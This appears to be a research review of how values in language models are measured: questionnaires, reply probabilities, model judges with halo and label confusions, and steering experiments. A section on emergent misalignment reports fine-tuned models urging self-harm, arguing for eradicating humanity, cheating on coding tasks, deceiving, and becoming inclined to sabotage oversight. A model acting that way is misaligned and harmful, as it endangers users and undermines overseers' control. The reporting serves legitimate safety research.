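The uniformity also makes it hard to fill in the matrix. Suppose that ratings and choices of benevolence correlate at *r* among people. Among models, the same relation holds, but benevolence varies only *u* times as much, while everything else that affects the choices varies as before. The correlation falls to

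*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If *r* is .5 and *u* is .2, the result is .11. Researchers would need nearly 300 independent models to distinguish that from zero, and this study had ten. They could therefore learn little from a low correlation about whether the questionnaire works. Correlations between different values would shrink as well, which could be mistaken for good discriminant validity.

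*Knowing But Not Doing* reports no correlation across respondents for any single value, either between the two methods or within one. These correlations could be estimated roughly from the 47 people's data, but not from the ten models'.

### Choosing replies by who agrees with them

An action in VALACT-15K is labelled benevolent because a language model wrote it to be benevolent. Two experts checked the labels by picking out the action for a given value in 50 questions, and their choices matched the labels 91.3% of the time. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, object to such labels because a reply that looks benevolent may not be the one that benevolent people agree with. They tested texts from two older datasets and found that only 5% of the texts from one and 10% from the other appealed to people who held the labelled value.

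Their own method uses people's values to label the replies:

1. They collected 104 questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five varied replies to each.
2. About 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts.
3. The same people filled in Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire.
4. A reply counts towards a value if its ratings correlate with people's scores on that value at .3 or more, with a significance level below 5%.

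The last step requires a reply to be related to its value, but does not require that relation to be stronger than its relation to any other value. A reply that correlates at .45 with universalism and .32 with benevolence counts towards both. One that correlates at .31 with universalism and .29 with benevolence counts towards universalism alone, although it hardly distinguishes the two. The questionnaire in step 3 also separates neighbouring values poorly, and because the labels depend on it, they do too.

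*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same replies, reports 286 value labels on 221 replies. Some replies therefore count towards more than one value, and this overlap alone makes the values' scores correlate. If two values have 20 replies each and share five of them, their scores will correlate at 5/20 = .25 even if no two replies are related.

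Many of the labels may also be due to chance. Pairing 520 replies with ten values gives 5,200 correlations, and 549 of these were significant and stronger than .3 in either direction. With 46 raters, about 4% of correlations, or roughly 220, would pass that threshold by chance. The sample also misses real correlations. Han and colleagues say it gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3, but the standard formula gives only about 50%.

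They then had 44 models rate the replies on the same six-point scale. Cronbach's alpha ranged from .76 for tradition to .96 for power. High alphas are easy to reach with many items. Power has 64 replies, so an average correlation of .27 between them is enough to give .96. Agreeing with a reply also always raises the score for its value, and Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that a response bias can produce high alphas under these conditions. Han and colleagues averaged the ratings over both directions of the scale, but this doesn't remove any preference for the answer "like me".

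One of their experiments raises doubts about whether the benevolence and security scores are distinct. When they prompted GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by 0.11 and its security score by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o doesn't understand benevolence well. But the benevolence score may instead have had little room to rise, or the replies labelled as security may sound caring.

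Han and colleagues don't report how the ten scores correlate across the 44 models, so the within-method entries are missing. They also don't compare the scores with the models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, which would have supplied the cross-method entries.

### How likely a model is to write each reply

Rating a reply is still a kind of self-description. Song and colleagues instead gave eight open models the original questions and calculated how probable each model found each prepared reply. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. A model's score for a value is

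average over questions of (average log-probability of the replies labelled with that value).

The models also answered the 40-item and 21-item versions of Schwartz's questionnaire, along with a long and a short Big Five inventory. Song and colleagues ranked the values within each model and correlated the rankings. They did this with the probability of the whole reply, and again with the average per token:

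| Comparison | Whole reply | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Values, long and short questionnaire | .74 | .74 |
| Values, long questionnaire and replies | .31 | −.04 |
| Values, short questionnaire and replies | .28 | −.16 |
| Big Five, long and short inventory | .77 | .77 |
| Big Five, long inventory and replies | .26 | .17 |
| Big Five, short inventory and replies | .11 | .14 |

The two value questionnaires agree far more closely with each other than with the replies, partly because the short one derives from the long one.

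The modest agreement of about .3 disappears when the effect of reply length is removed. Every extra token lowers the probability of a whole reply, so a value with shorter replies gets a higher score in every model. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored −162 for benevolence and −205 for hedonism. If each token adds an average of −2, hedonistic replies that are 22 tokens longer would be enough to produce this gap. Benevolence came first in seven of the eight models, which could be due to either the models or the lengths of the replies.

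### Can the models tell what an item measures?

Song and colleagues suspected that questionnaire answers look consistent because the items reveal what they measure. In the 40-item questionnaire, the value each item belongs to explained 53% of the variance in a model's ratings on average, compared with 23% for random labels. For the replies, the value labels explained about 4% of the variance in probability, the same as random labels.

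The 53% does not by itself show that a model distinguishes ten values. A model that gave every power and achievement item a 2 and every other item a 5 would reach 100%, even though it sorts items into only two groups.

Models could usually tell which value a questionnaire item measured, but not which value a reply was labelled with. On an index where 1 is perfect recognition, they averaged about .7 for the value questionnaires and .09 for the replies. Answering "yes" to every label would score about .12 on the replies. The accidental labels probably contribute to the low score on replies, since nobody could recognise a value that a reply was labelled with only by chance.

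As a more direct test, Song and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire items to hide what they measured. For the Big Five, the variance explained by the traits fell from 49% to 24%. For values, it fell from 53% to 43%, which was not a statistically significant drop. The rewritten value items were still fairly easy to recognise (.63, compared with .70 before), so this was a weak test for values.

Comparisons of four models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, support the same conclusion. Tuning raised the share of variance that values explained from 42% to 61% on the original items but made no difference on the rewritten ones. With only four pairs of models, the difference between the two effects was just short of statistical significance.

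### Does the second method measure values at all?

If value labels explain no more of the variance in the replies than random labels do, the differences between a model's ten reply scores may be mostly noise. A noisy profile would correlate weakly with any questionnaire, even a perfectly valid one. Interpreting the matrix requires a reliability estimate for the reply scores, for example from two separate sets of replies, but Song and colleagues don't report one.

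The researchers assigned the labels using one part of the human sample, then tested them on the rest. The labels explained 8.4% of the variance in how much the remaining people agreed with the replies, compared with 2.3% by chance. Under the same procedure, they explained only 2.2% of the variance in the models' probabilities. So the labels aren't all accidental, but the probabilities don't reflect them. Either the models have no consistent values when they write replies, or the probability of a prepared reply is a poor measure of those values.

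People's questionnaire scores also predicted which replies they agreed with, though the partial correlation was only .06. Single ratings are noisy, so the correlation would be stronger over many replies. Still, it would be unreasonable to expect near-perfect agreement between a model's questionnaire scores and its choices or free text.

The questionnaires and the replies also differed when models were given personas. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as someone else, such as a man, a woman, or a person on the political left or right. They compared the resulting changes in the ten values with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. On an index from −1 for opposite changes to 1 for matching ones, the questionnaires averaged .60 and .47, and the replies averaged −.03.

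That average is near zero because large positive and negative scores cancel out. The replies scored −.59 for men and +.62 for women, and −.69 for the right and +.65 for the left. Real men and women differ from the average in roughly opposite directions, so these figures mean that both personas changed the replies in much the same way. The models seem to have reacted more to being given a persona than to which persona it was.

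### Filling in the matrix for eight models

Song and colleagues published each model's score on each value, so readers can calculate the entries they left out. The table shows how values correlate across the eight models on the 40-item questionnaire, before and after centring.

| Pair of values | What Schwartz expects | Raw ratings | Centred ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence and universalism | positive | +.88 | +.69 |
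| Power and achievement | positive | +.90 | +.47 |
| Benevolence and power | negative | +.35 | −.39 |
| Self-direction and security | negative | +.87 | .00 |
| Stimulation and conformity | negative | +.89 | −.64 |

In the raw ratings, all five pairs correlate positively, including the three that should conflict, mainly because some models rate everything higher than others do. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.7 across the ten values and Qwen3-30B averaged 5.3. Differences in level account for about three quarters of the variance between models, which implies an average correlation of roughly .7 between values, compared with the +.27 that Borg and Bardi found in people. Each model answered with the scale in both directions, so a preference for the first or last option can't explain the differences in level.

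After centring, four of the five pairs have the expected sign. Self-direction and security, the pair that best separates Schwartz's theory from positivity, have a correlation of zero. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −.70 to +.70, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. The models also come from only four families.

The cross-method entries need centring too, because the log-probabilities of different models aren't directly comparable. After centring both sets of scores, and using whole-reply probabilities, the same value correlates across methods at

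| Value | Questionnaire and replies |
|---|---|
| Conformity | +.79 |
| Universalism | +.74 |
| Self-direction | +.58 |
| Achievement | +.51 |
| Power | +.32 |
| Tradition | +.16 |
| Benevolence | +.10 |
| Security | +.06 |
| Stimulation | +.02 |
| Hedonism | −.28 |

The average correlation is .30. Together, these figures are weak evidence of some agreement between the methods about how models differ, but a single correlation of .30 from eight models has a 95% confidence interval from −.51 to .83.

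The largest entry is hard to interpret without the other cells. Questionnaire conformity correlates at +.79 with the probability of conformist replies but at −.92 with the probability of traditional ones, although conformity and tradition are neighbours on the circle. The −.92 is largely due to Gemma3-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and the tradition score rests on only ten questions, so neither figure supports a strong conclusion.

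### Is the questionnaire invalid, or do stated and enacted values differ?

Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaire scores alone aren't evidence of how models tend to respond to users. This follows from their results whether or not the questionnaire measures something real. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives cautious advice should not rely on how highly the chatbot rates security on a questionnaire.

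Disagreement between the questionnaire and other measures does not by itself show that the questionnaire is invalid. Its recognisable items and the large differences in overall rating both count against it. But in *Knowing But Not Doing*, people's ratings also correlated only weakly with their choices (.41, compared with .32 for models), so rejecting the questionnaire for models on this basis would cast nearly as much doubt on its use with people. Where the questionnaire disagrees with free-text replies, it is unclear which measure is at fault.

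The other reading is that stated and enacted values are different constructs, so a model can endorse tradition in the abstract and rarely act on it. If so, two different behavioural methods should agree with each other on each value more strongly than either agrees with the questionnaire. For instance, models that choose security more often in the VALACT-15K scenarios should also be more likely to write the replies labelled with security. Neither study compares two behavioural methods in this way. If the two methods also disagreed, there would be little reason to speak of an enacted value of security, because each score would mostly reflect its own set of scenarios.

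Questionnaire ratings and scenario choices can agree closely. Zhang and colleagues found high correlations between the two for the same personality trait when models played personas. But their prompts gave the models a character to portray, and the characters differed a great deal. A model answering as itself has no such description to follow, and its choices differ little from those of other models. Both factors could lower the agreement even if the questionnaire and the scenarios measured the same values.

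## When software or a model does the scoring

Free text needs a scorer, and a scorer can merge two values even if the respondent kept them apart.

### Counting words from a list

The simplest scorer is a dictionary that assigns words to values. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, used one with 1,068 words, which assigns words such as "danger" and "caution" to security. They asked an early version of ChatGPT to elaborate five times on each of the 57 items in Schwartz's revised questionnaire and counted the dictionary words in the 285 answers. In other runs, the prompt contained only the definition or the name of a value.

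On average, about 42% of the dictionary words in a text came from the list for the value in the prompt. An even spread over ten lists would give 10%, though this baseline is rough because the lists differ in length. When the prompts were questionnaire items, the matching list always had the highest count.

The values concerned with other people were harder to tell apart. When the prompt was only the name of the part of universalism that covers equality and justice, the answers contained more benevolence words than universalism words. Fischer and colleagues also mapped the values by how their word counts correlated. One dimension of the map matched Schwartz's circle fairly well, scoring .83 to .92 on an index where .85 usually counts as a match. The other scored only .41 to .53, largely because universalism was close to conformity and security.

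We can't tell from this whether ChatGPT or the dictionary merged the values. The dictionary counts "society" as a universalism word, for instance, but a text about social order will contain it too. The dictionary also did poorly at identifying the values in the questionnaire items themselves. Testing a scorer separately from the model requires texts whose main value is already known.

### Which values models mistake for one another

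Chetvergov and colleagues' 1,000 Russian texts, 100 for each value, provide such a test. Each model ranked the three values that best fitted each text. Across the 20 models in the main analysis, the first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among the three 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, was right on its first choice for 85.9% of the texts.

In 50.9% of the errors, the model chose a value next to the correct one on the circle. Random wrong labels would give 22%, because two of the nine wrong labels are neighbours. Chetvergov and colleagues used a stricter baseline of 24.4%, which they got by shuffling each model's wrong labels among its errors to account for models overusing certain labels.

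Several of the confusions go mostly one way:

| Confusion | Share of texts | Share in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism labelled as benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity labelled as security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition labelled as conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation labelled as hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Chetvergov and colleagues examined 62 texts that at least half of the models had misclassified in the same way. In 23 of them, the models classified concern for everyone as care for particular people. In others, they classified following a rule as wanting the safety that the rule brings.

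These errors distort a profile even when the respondent is perfectly balanced. Suppose a respondent writes 100 texts for each value, and the scorer makes only the three mostly one-way confusions, in both directions:

| Value | Texts written | Texts labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 100 | 73 |
| Benevolence | 100 | 127 |
| Tradition | 100 | 89 |
| Conformity | 100 | 97 |
| Security | 100 | 115 |

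Universalism, for example, loses 29.5 texts to benevolence and gains 2.9. The respondent now appears to care much more about friends and family than about humanity, and more about safety than about custom. Conformity's total is almost right only because the texts it gains from tradition nearly replace those it loses to security. Counting all errors, the models labeled 5.8% of the texts as universalism and 6.7% as tradition, when each should have been 10%.

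Combining values into broader groups removes some scoring errors, such as confusing universalism with benevolence, because both belong to self-transcendence. But in 55.5% of the errors, the model chose a value from the wrong broad group. As a result, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

### How mislabelling creates correlations

Confusions also affect how scores correlate across respondents. The models correctly labelled 81.8% of the benevolence texts and 47.5% of the universalism texts. If we ignore the other eight values,

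- benevolence score = .818 × benevolence texts + .295 × universalism texts
- universalism score = .475 × universalism texts + .029 × benevolence texts.

If the numbers of benevolence and universalism texts vary equally and independently across respondents, the covariance of the two scores is .818 × .029 + .295 × .475 = .164, in units of the variance of the text counts. Their variances are .756 and .226, so they correlate at .164 / √(.756 × .226), or about .40. A real relation between the values would add to this correlation.

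Schwartz also expects these neighbouring values to correlate positively. Since about half of all scoring errors fall on neighbouring values, those errors alone can produce part of the circular pattern. A circular pattern in scored free text is therefore weaker evidence about the respondents than the same pattern in questionnaire ratings.

The size of the problem depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. If a scorer with that error rate recognises 80% of benevolence texts and never labels them as universalism, its scores for the two values will correlate at about .71 even if the values are unrelated.

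Researchers who know their scorer's error rates can partly undo the distortion by solving the two equations for the number of texts that express each value. Suppose the average scorer labels 60 of a respondent's texts as benevolence and 20 as universalism. The solution is about 59 benevolence texts and 38 universalism texts, so a ratio of three to one becomes roughly three to two. The correction requires error rates for the same model on similar texts, and it amplifies noise when two values are hard to tell apart.

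### Where the correct labels came from

These error rates are only as reliable as the labels treated as correct. Chetvergov and colleagues first had two models label texts, and the models agreed on 14,516 of the 43,165 that both had labelled. From those 14,516 texts, the researchers kept 100 of the highest-scoring for each value. Two people then labelled every selected text independently.

At least one of the two people chose the models' label for 95.0% of the texts, and both chose it for 61.1%. The two people agreed with each other on 62.4%. Some of the errors may therefore be reasonable readings of texts that express more than one value.

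Doubtful labels don't explain most of the errors, though. On the 611 texts where both people confirmed the label, the models' accuracy was 70.6%, only slightly higher than before, and the main confusions remained. Selecting texts on which two models agree favours clear cases, so accuracy on ordinary text could well be lower. But the people had definitions and examples of each value, while the models saw only the names, so adding definitions to the prompt might prevent some of the confusions.

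A single human annotator's choice matched the reference label 78.1% of the time, less often than Gemma-4-26B's. Gemma may be better at the task than the annotators. But since models supplied the labels, the gap may also arise because models tend to read texts alike.

### Scorers with different thresholds

Models also differ in how readily they find any value at all. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected 588 morals that people in 14 language groups had written after reading summaries of novels. They compared these with 392 morals by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same two models then acted as scorers and decided, for each of Schwartz's ten values, whether a moral expressed it. The share of morals that expressed none of the ten was:

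| Morals written by | GPT-4o as scorer | Gemini as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| Models | 2.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o's labels suggest that people often draw lessons outside Schwartz's ten values, while Gemini's labels suggest that they rarely do. Yet the two scorers agreed on 85.3% of the individual labels, and their rankings of the values by frequency correlated at .87. When most labels are "no", two scorers can agree often by chance. For example, if one scorer labels 20% of items "yes" and the other labels 30% "yes", they will agree on 62% of labels by chance (.2 × .3 + .8 × .7).

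If one scorer labels every respondent's texts, a low threshold raises everyone's scores but doesn't necessarily affect the correlations much. A low threshold becomes a problem when researchers use different scorers for different respondents, because those whose scorer has the lower threshold will score higher on every value.

Writing style can have a similar effect even with a single scorer. Both scorers found values more often in morals written by models, and Wu and Piper suggest that models express common values more explicitly than people do. Respondents who spell out their values would then score higher on many of them than those who leave them implied. This difference would look like a shared factor in their values, although it comes from how they write.

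Large differences between scorers also appear in tasks unrelated to values. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge the accuracy of answers to questions, among other things. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 points, although accuracy rarely changed much.

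Even updating the scoring model to a newer version can shift the scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 models that marked the same 977 Brazilian student essays on a 1,000-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points less on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If researchers switch versions halfway through a study of values, a shift like this could lower all the later respondents' scores together.

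### Halo in models that mark essays

Researchers often call a model that scores text a judge, and judges may show halo as human raters do. Sunkavalli registered an analysis plan before data collection and tested for halo on the Brazilian essays, which each judge marked on five criteria. The results concern essays, so applying them to value scores is an inference.

Each judge's marks on the five criteria correlated at .48 to .79 on average. These raw correlations don't prove halo, because the qualities themselves may be related. Trained human raters had similar raw correlations, from .54 to .74, on a different set of essays. To remove the real differences in quality, Sunkavalli computed what is called residual halo:

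1. Fit a statistical model that predicts each mark from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion.
2. Subtract the predicted mark from the actual one and standardise the difference, or residual.
3. For each judge, correlate the residuals for every pair of criteria and average the ten correlations.

If a judge marks many essays higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, the residuals will correlate. The residual correlation averaged .264 across the 12 judges and ranged from .15 to .49.

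The planned comparison was with trained people who had marked English essays, whose residual halo averaged .148. The difference of .116 just exceeded the required margin of .10, so the judges appeared to have more halo. But the essays and criteria were different. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges mark the English essays on the same criteria as the people, and the result reversed:

| English essays | Model judges | Median judge | Two human raters |
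|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not in the original plan. The human raters' own residual halo was also much higher when the statistical model included both people and the judges (.36 to .59) than when it included only people (.00 to .26).

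A likely reason is that the 11 judges outnumber the two people, so the judges largely determine the estimate of each essay's quality. A person who thinks more highly of an essay than the judges do will have positive residuals on every criterion, even if that person distinguishes the criteria well. If such disagreement makes up 40% of the variance in the residuals, and the rest is specific to each criterion, the residuals for different criteria will correlate at .40. Residual halo therefore depends partly on who else is in the analysis, so figures from different studies aren't comparable.

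### Benchmarks whose criteria collapse together

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found much higher correlations in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that compares chatbots on 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared each answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above .93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges treat supposedly distinct criteria as nearly interchangeable.

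Some of this overlap may be real. Better chatbots probably give answers that are both more correct and more complete, and the study has no human scores on each criterion to show how closely the criteria should correlate. Residual halo would be more informative than raw correlations. Some criteria were also more distinct than others. Conciseness, for example, scored well on Feuer and colleagues' index of validity, which combines internal consistency with distinctness from the other criteria.

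The criterion scores also often failed to explain the overall verdicts of the four judges, all of which are now old models. The best statistical model left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Judges can therefore give similar scores on all the criteria and still base the verdict on something else, or give it partly at random.

A value test would fail in the same way if its scorer rated every text on ten values but the scores mostly reflected whether the text sounds good.

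### Scoring one criterion at a time

One remedy is to ask for each score in a separate conversation. When a model gives several scores in one answer, the earlier scores become part of the input for the later ones, so an early high score can raise those that follow. Sunkavalli tried separate scoring with six inexpensive judges on 125 essays. Residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from .31 to .16.

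In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested judges on pairs of answers to questions about images. They selected cases where people preferred different answers on different criteria, for example because one answer was more detailed but less accurate. Their measure of sensitivity to trade-offs is the percentage of these cases in which the judge also preferred different answers on the two criteria in at least one conflicting pair. A judge that follows its overall impression will prefer the same answer on every criterion.

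| Judge | Open-ended, separate | Open-ended, together | Reasoning, separate | Reasoning, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.0 | 38.8 | 84.4 | 58.7 |
| o4-mini | 64.6 | 58.7 | 83.5 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5 | 62.6 | 75.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 78.9 | 82.6 |

Scoring the criteria together made GPT-4o much less sensitive, despite an instruction in the prompt to keep them independent. GPT-5 hardly changed, and its verdicts on individual criteria matched people's slightly more often under joint scoring. Newer models may therefore have less need for separate scoring, but one model is weak evidence for that.

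Scoring each criterion separately doesn't always make a large difference. In Feuer and colleagues' data, it changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of chatbots, so they don't attribute the collapse to joint scoring. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the main conclusions about the judges' accuracy and the similarity of their errors were the same whether the judges scored one criterion at a time or all together.

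These results are compatible if halo has more than one source. Separate conversations prevent one score from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole text each time. An answer's warmth and fluency may therefore raise both its benevolence score and its security score, even when the two are scored in separate conversations.

When models choose one main value per text, as they did in the Russian study, a good impression of the text can't raise all ten scores. But the resulting counts are ipsative, so they can't show whether a shared factor exists. This method also discards any other values the text expresses.

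### Checking a scorer

Researchers often check a scorer by seeing whether a second model agrees with it. Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest this is a weak check. They compared model judges from several companies with human labels for essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On all seven sets of texts with graded ratings, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For one set of chatbot replies, agreement was .66 among the judges and .31 with the labels, on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

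The judges also made the same mistakes. When one of them, Jev, which returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, was confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this agreement may come from noisy labels or from rating conventions that the judges share and the people don't. Either way, two models that score the same free text are closer to two runs of one method than to two different methods in Campbell and Fiske's sense. Texts selected because two models agree on them, like those in the Russian study, may also contain mistakes that both models made.

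Small edits to a text test this more directly. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed the correct verdict, according to human annotators. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that called for a different verdict. A judge that gave every text the same verdict would score 100% on the style edits.

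All seven judges also noticed an increase in a claim's scope more often than an increase in its certainty. Chen and colleagues point out that a combined score for overclaiming would hide this difference.

The same method would also work for value scorers. Changing "everyone should be able to see a doctor" to "my parents should be able to see a doctor" should move the label from universalism towards benevolence, but making the sentence longer or more formal should leave the label unchanged.

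## Training and steering experiments

The shared component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires might partly reflect a real difference between models, such as how thoroughly each has learned to act as a pleasant assistant. Psychologists had a similar dispute over the general factor of personality. Correlations can't distinguish a common cause inside the models from a common fault in the questionnaires, because both make scores rise together. Changing one disposition in a model and measuring the others is more informative.

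### Values changed by values measured

In the ideal experiment, researchers make several copies of a model, train each toward a different value, and then measure all the values in every copy. The results form a table with a row for each value changed and a column for each value measured. These invented figures show changes from the original model in two cases:

| Trained toward | Separate values: benevolence | Security | Power | One factor: benevolence | Security | Power |
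|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +1.0 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.80 | −0.70 |
| Security | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.72 | −0.63 |
| Power | −0.4 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −0.80 | +0.70 |

When the values are separate, the diagonal entries are much larger than the others. Benevolence and power still affect each other, as Schwartz's theory predicts.

In the one-factor case, training only makes the model better or worse in general. Each entry is the strength of that general change (1.0, 0.9 or −1.0) multiplied by how strongly the measured score responds to it (1.0, 0.8 or −0.7). Every diagonal entry is still positive, so a researcher who measured only the trained value would report three successes. But in the security column, training toward benevolence has a larger effect than training toward security.

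If training a model on one value changes its scores on all the others, that doesn't prove the values share a cause in the model. The model may have learned to pick higher numbers, which a second method of measurement could reveal. Or the training may have been too broad, for example because the texts meant to teach security also expressed kindness.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that dispositions can move together concerns bad behaviour rather than values. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves,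 suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and coherent answers below 30 counted as misaligned.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training models on incorrect advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

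Wang and colleagues then looked for a cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, software that breaks a model's internal activity into directions called features. Of its 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest is active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. They suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them and who also behaves badly elsewhere.

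This is good evidence that a shared factor can be real. The models answered in free text, so a preference for high numbers can't explain the result. But the toxic persona led only to more illegal recommendations, not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

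*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three separately trained misaligned models shared three of their five most influential attention heads, which carry information between parts of a text. This overlap doesn't establish that the heads perform the same computation in each model.

Harmful examples in a prompt can also cause misalignment without any training, but *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that the effect depends on how they are presented. When eight examples of bad financial advice appeared as demonstrations, 32.4% of the scored answers were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same advice appeared as documents.

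### One misalignment rate and eight behaviours

Domingues and colleagues tested how general the effect is. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviours on questions outside the training domain. Each behaviour had its own questions and scoring instructions, so a bad impression from one answer couldn't spread to the scores for the other behaviours. If *r* is how often a behaviour occurs, its shift is

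shift = (*r* after training − *r* before) / (1 − *r* before).

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the worst possible rate. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on good answers, nearly always to the same prompts.

| Behaviour | Shift after harmful training | Shift after good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | .43 | −.11 |
| Hallucination | .25 | .03 |
| Discrimination | .24 | −.01 |
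| Anti-human sentiment | .23 | .00 |
| Abusive content | .21 | .00 |
| Dangerous content | .18 | −.02 |
| Sycophancy | .13 | .00 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | .04 | −.02 |

Two of the datasets trained a measured behaviour directly, so they fill in a small part of the table comparing the behaviour changed with the behaviour measured. Averaged over the eight models, training to hallucinate raised hallucination by .61 and the other behaviours by .31. Training toward sycophancy raised sycophancy by .38, only slightly more than the .33 rise in the other behaviours. However, the figures for the trained behaviours are based on only 23 and 71 questions.

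The behaviours don't all change together, though. The misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight original questions correlated at .84 with the average shift, but left about 40% of the variance in the profiles unexplained. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates. In 68% of these pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than .20. Training on insecure code, for instance, produced a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions but still increased discrimination by .18.

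Some of this distinctness may come from measurement. Deception accounts for 63% of the largest differences between those pairs, and the scoring models agreed only moderately with a human annotator on deception (.44 and .36, where 0 is chance). The formula also magnifies changes in behaviours that were already common. Gemma-4-31B's deception rate rose by .123 from .703, which counts as a shift of about .123 / (1 − .703) = .41. Each result comes from a single training run. Answers also became less coherent in every model, though hardly at all in the most resistant ones.

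*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives clearer evidence that honesty and misalignment can be separate dispositions. Training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misaligned rate from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. The trained model was then steered toward honesty by adding a vector to its internal activity while it wrote. Two ways of doing this raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original 56.3%, but lowered the misaligned rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%. If honesty and misalignment were opposite ends of one disposition, a model more honest than the original should not have remained so misaligned.

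None of these behaviours is a Schwartz value, and developers try to prevent all of them. A general tendency toward good or bad conduct could affect all eight without making self-direction and security, which both sound good, any less distinct from each other. The experiments also change individual models drastically, and these changes may differ from the ordinary variation between models that questionnaires detect.

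### When a steering vector is broader than its name

Researchers often build a steering vector by recording a model's activity with and without an instruction and taking the average difference. But the vector may represent more than the value it is named after. Xu and Sun (*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, 2026) built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They scored each answer for both frameworks on a scale from 0 to 1.

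Prompting for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, for a combined difference of 0.75 to 1 point. The two vectors moved both scores in the same way, and even at the higher dose their effects on each score differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. Sometimes the two vectors produced the same answer word for word.

The two vectors can be written as

- Kantian vector = *s* + *d*
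- utilitarian vector = *s* − *d*,

where *s* is what they share and *d* is what separates them. The separating part made up only 5% to 8% of a vector's squared length. For vectors of equal length, that share is (1 − cosine) / 2, so the cosine between the two was about .84 to .90. The shared part resembled a request to apply any ethical framework at all.

Since the prompts worked, the models could clearly distinguish the frameworks. The same method produced distinct vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. A benevolence vector that also raises security might therefore contain a general request to express values. In that case, the increase in security would be weak evidence about how the model's own values are related.

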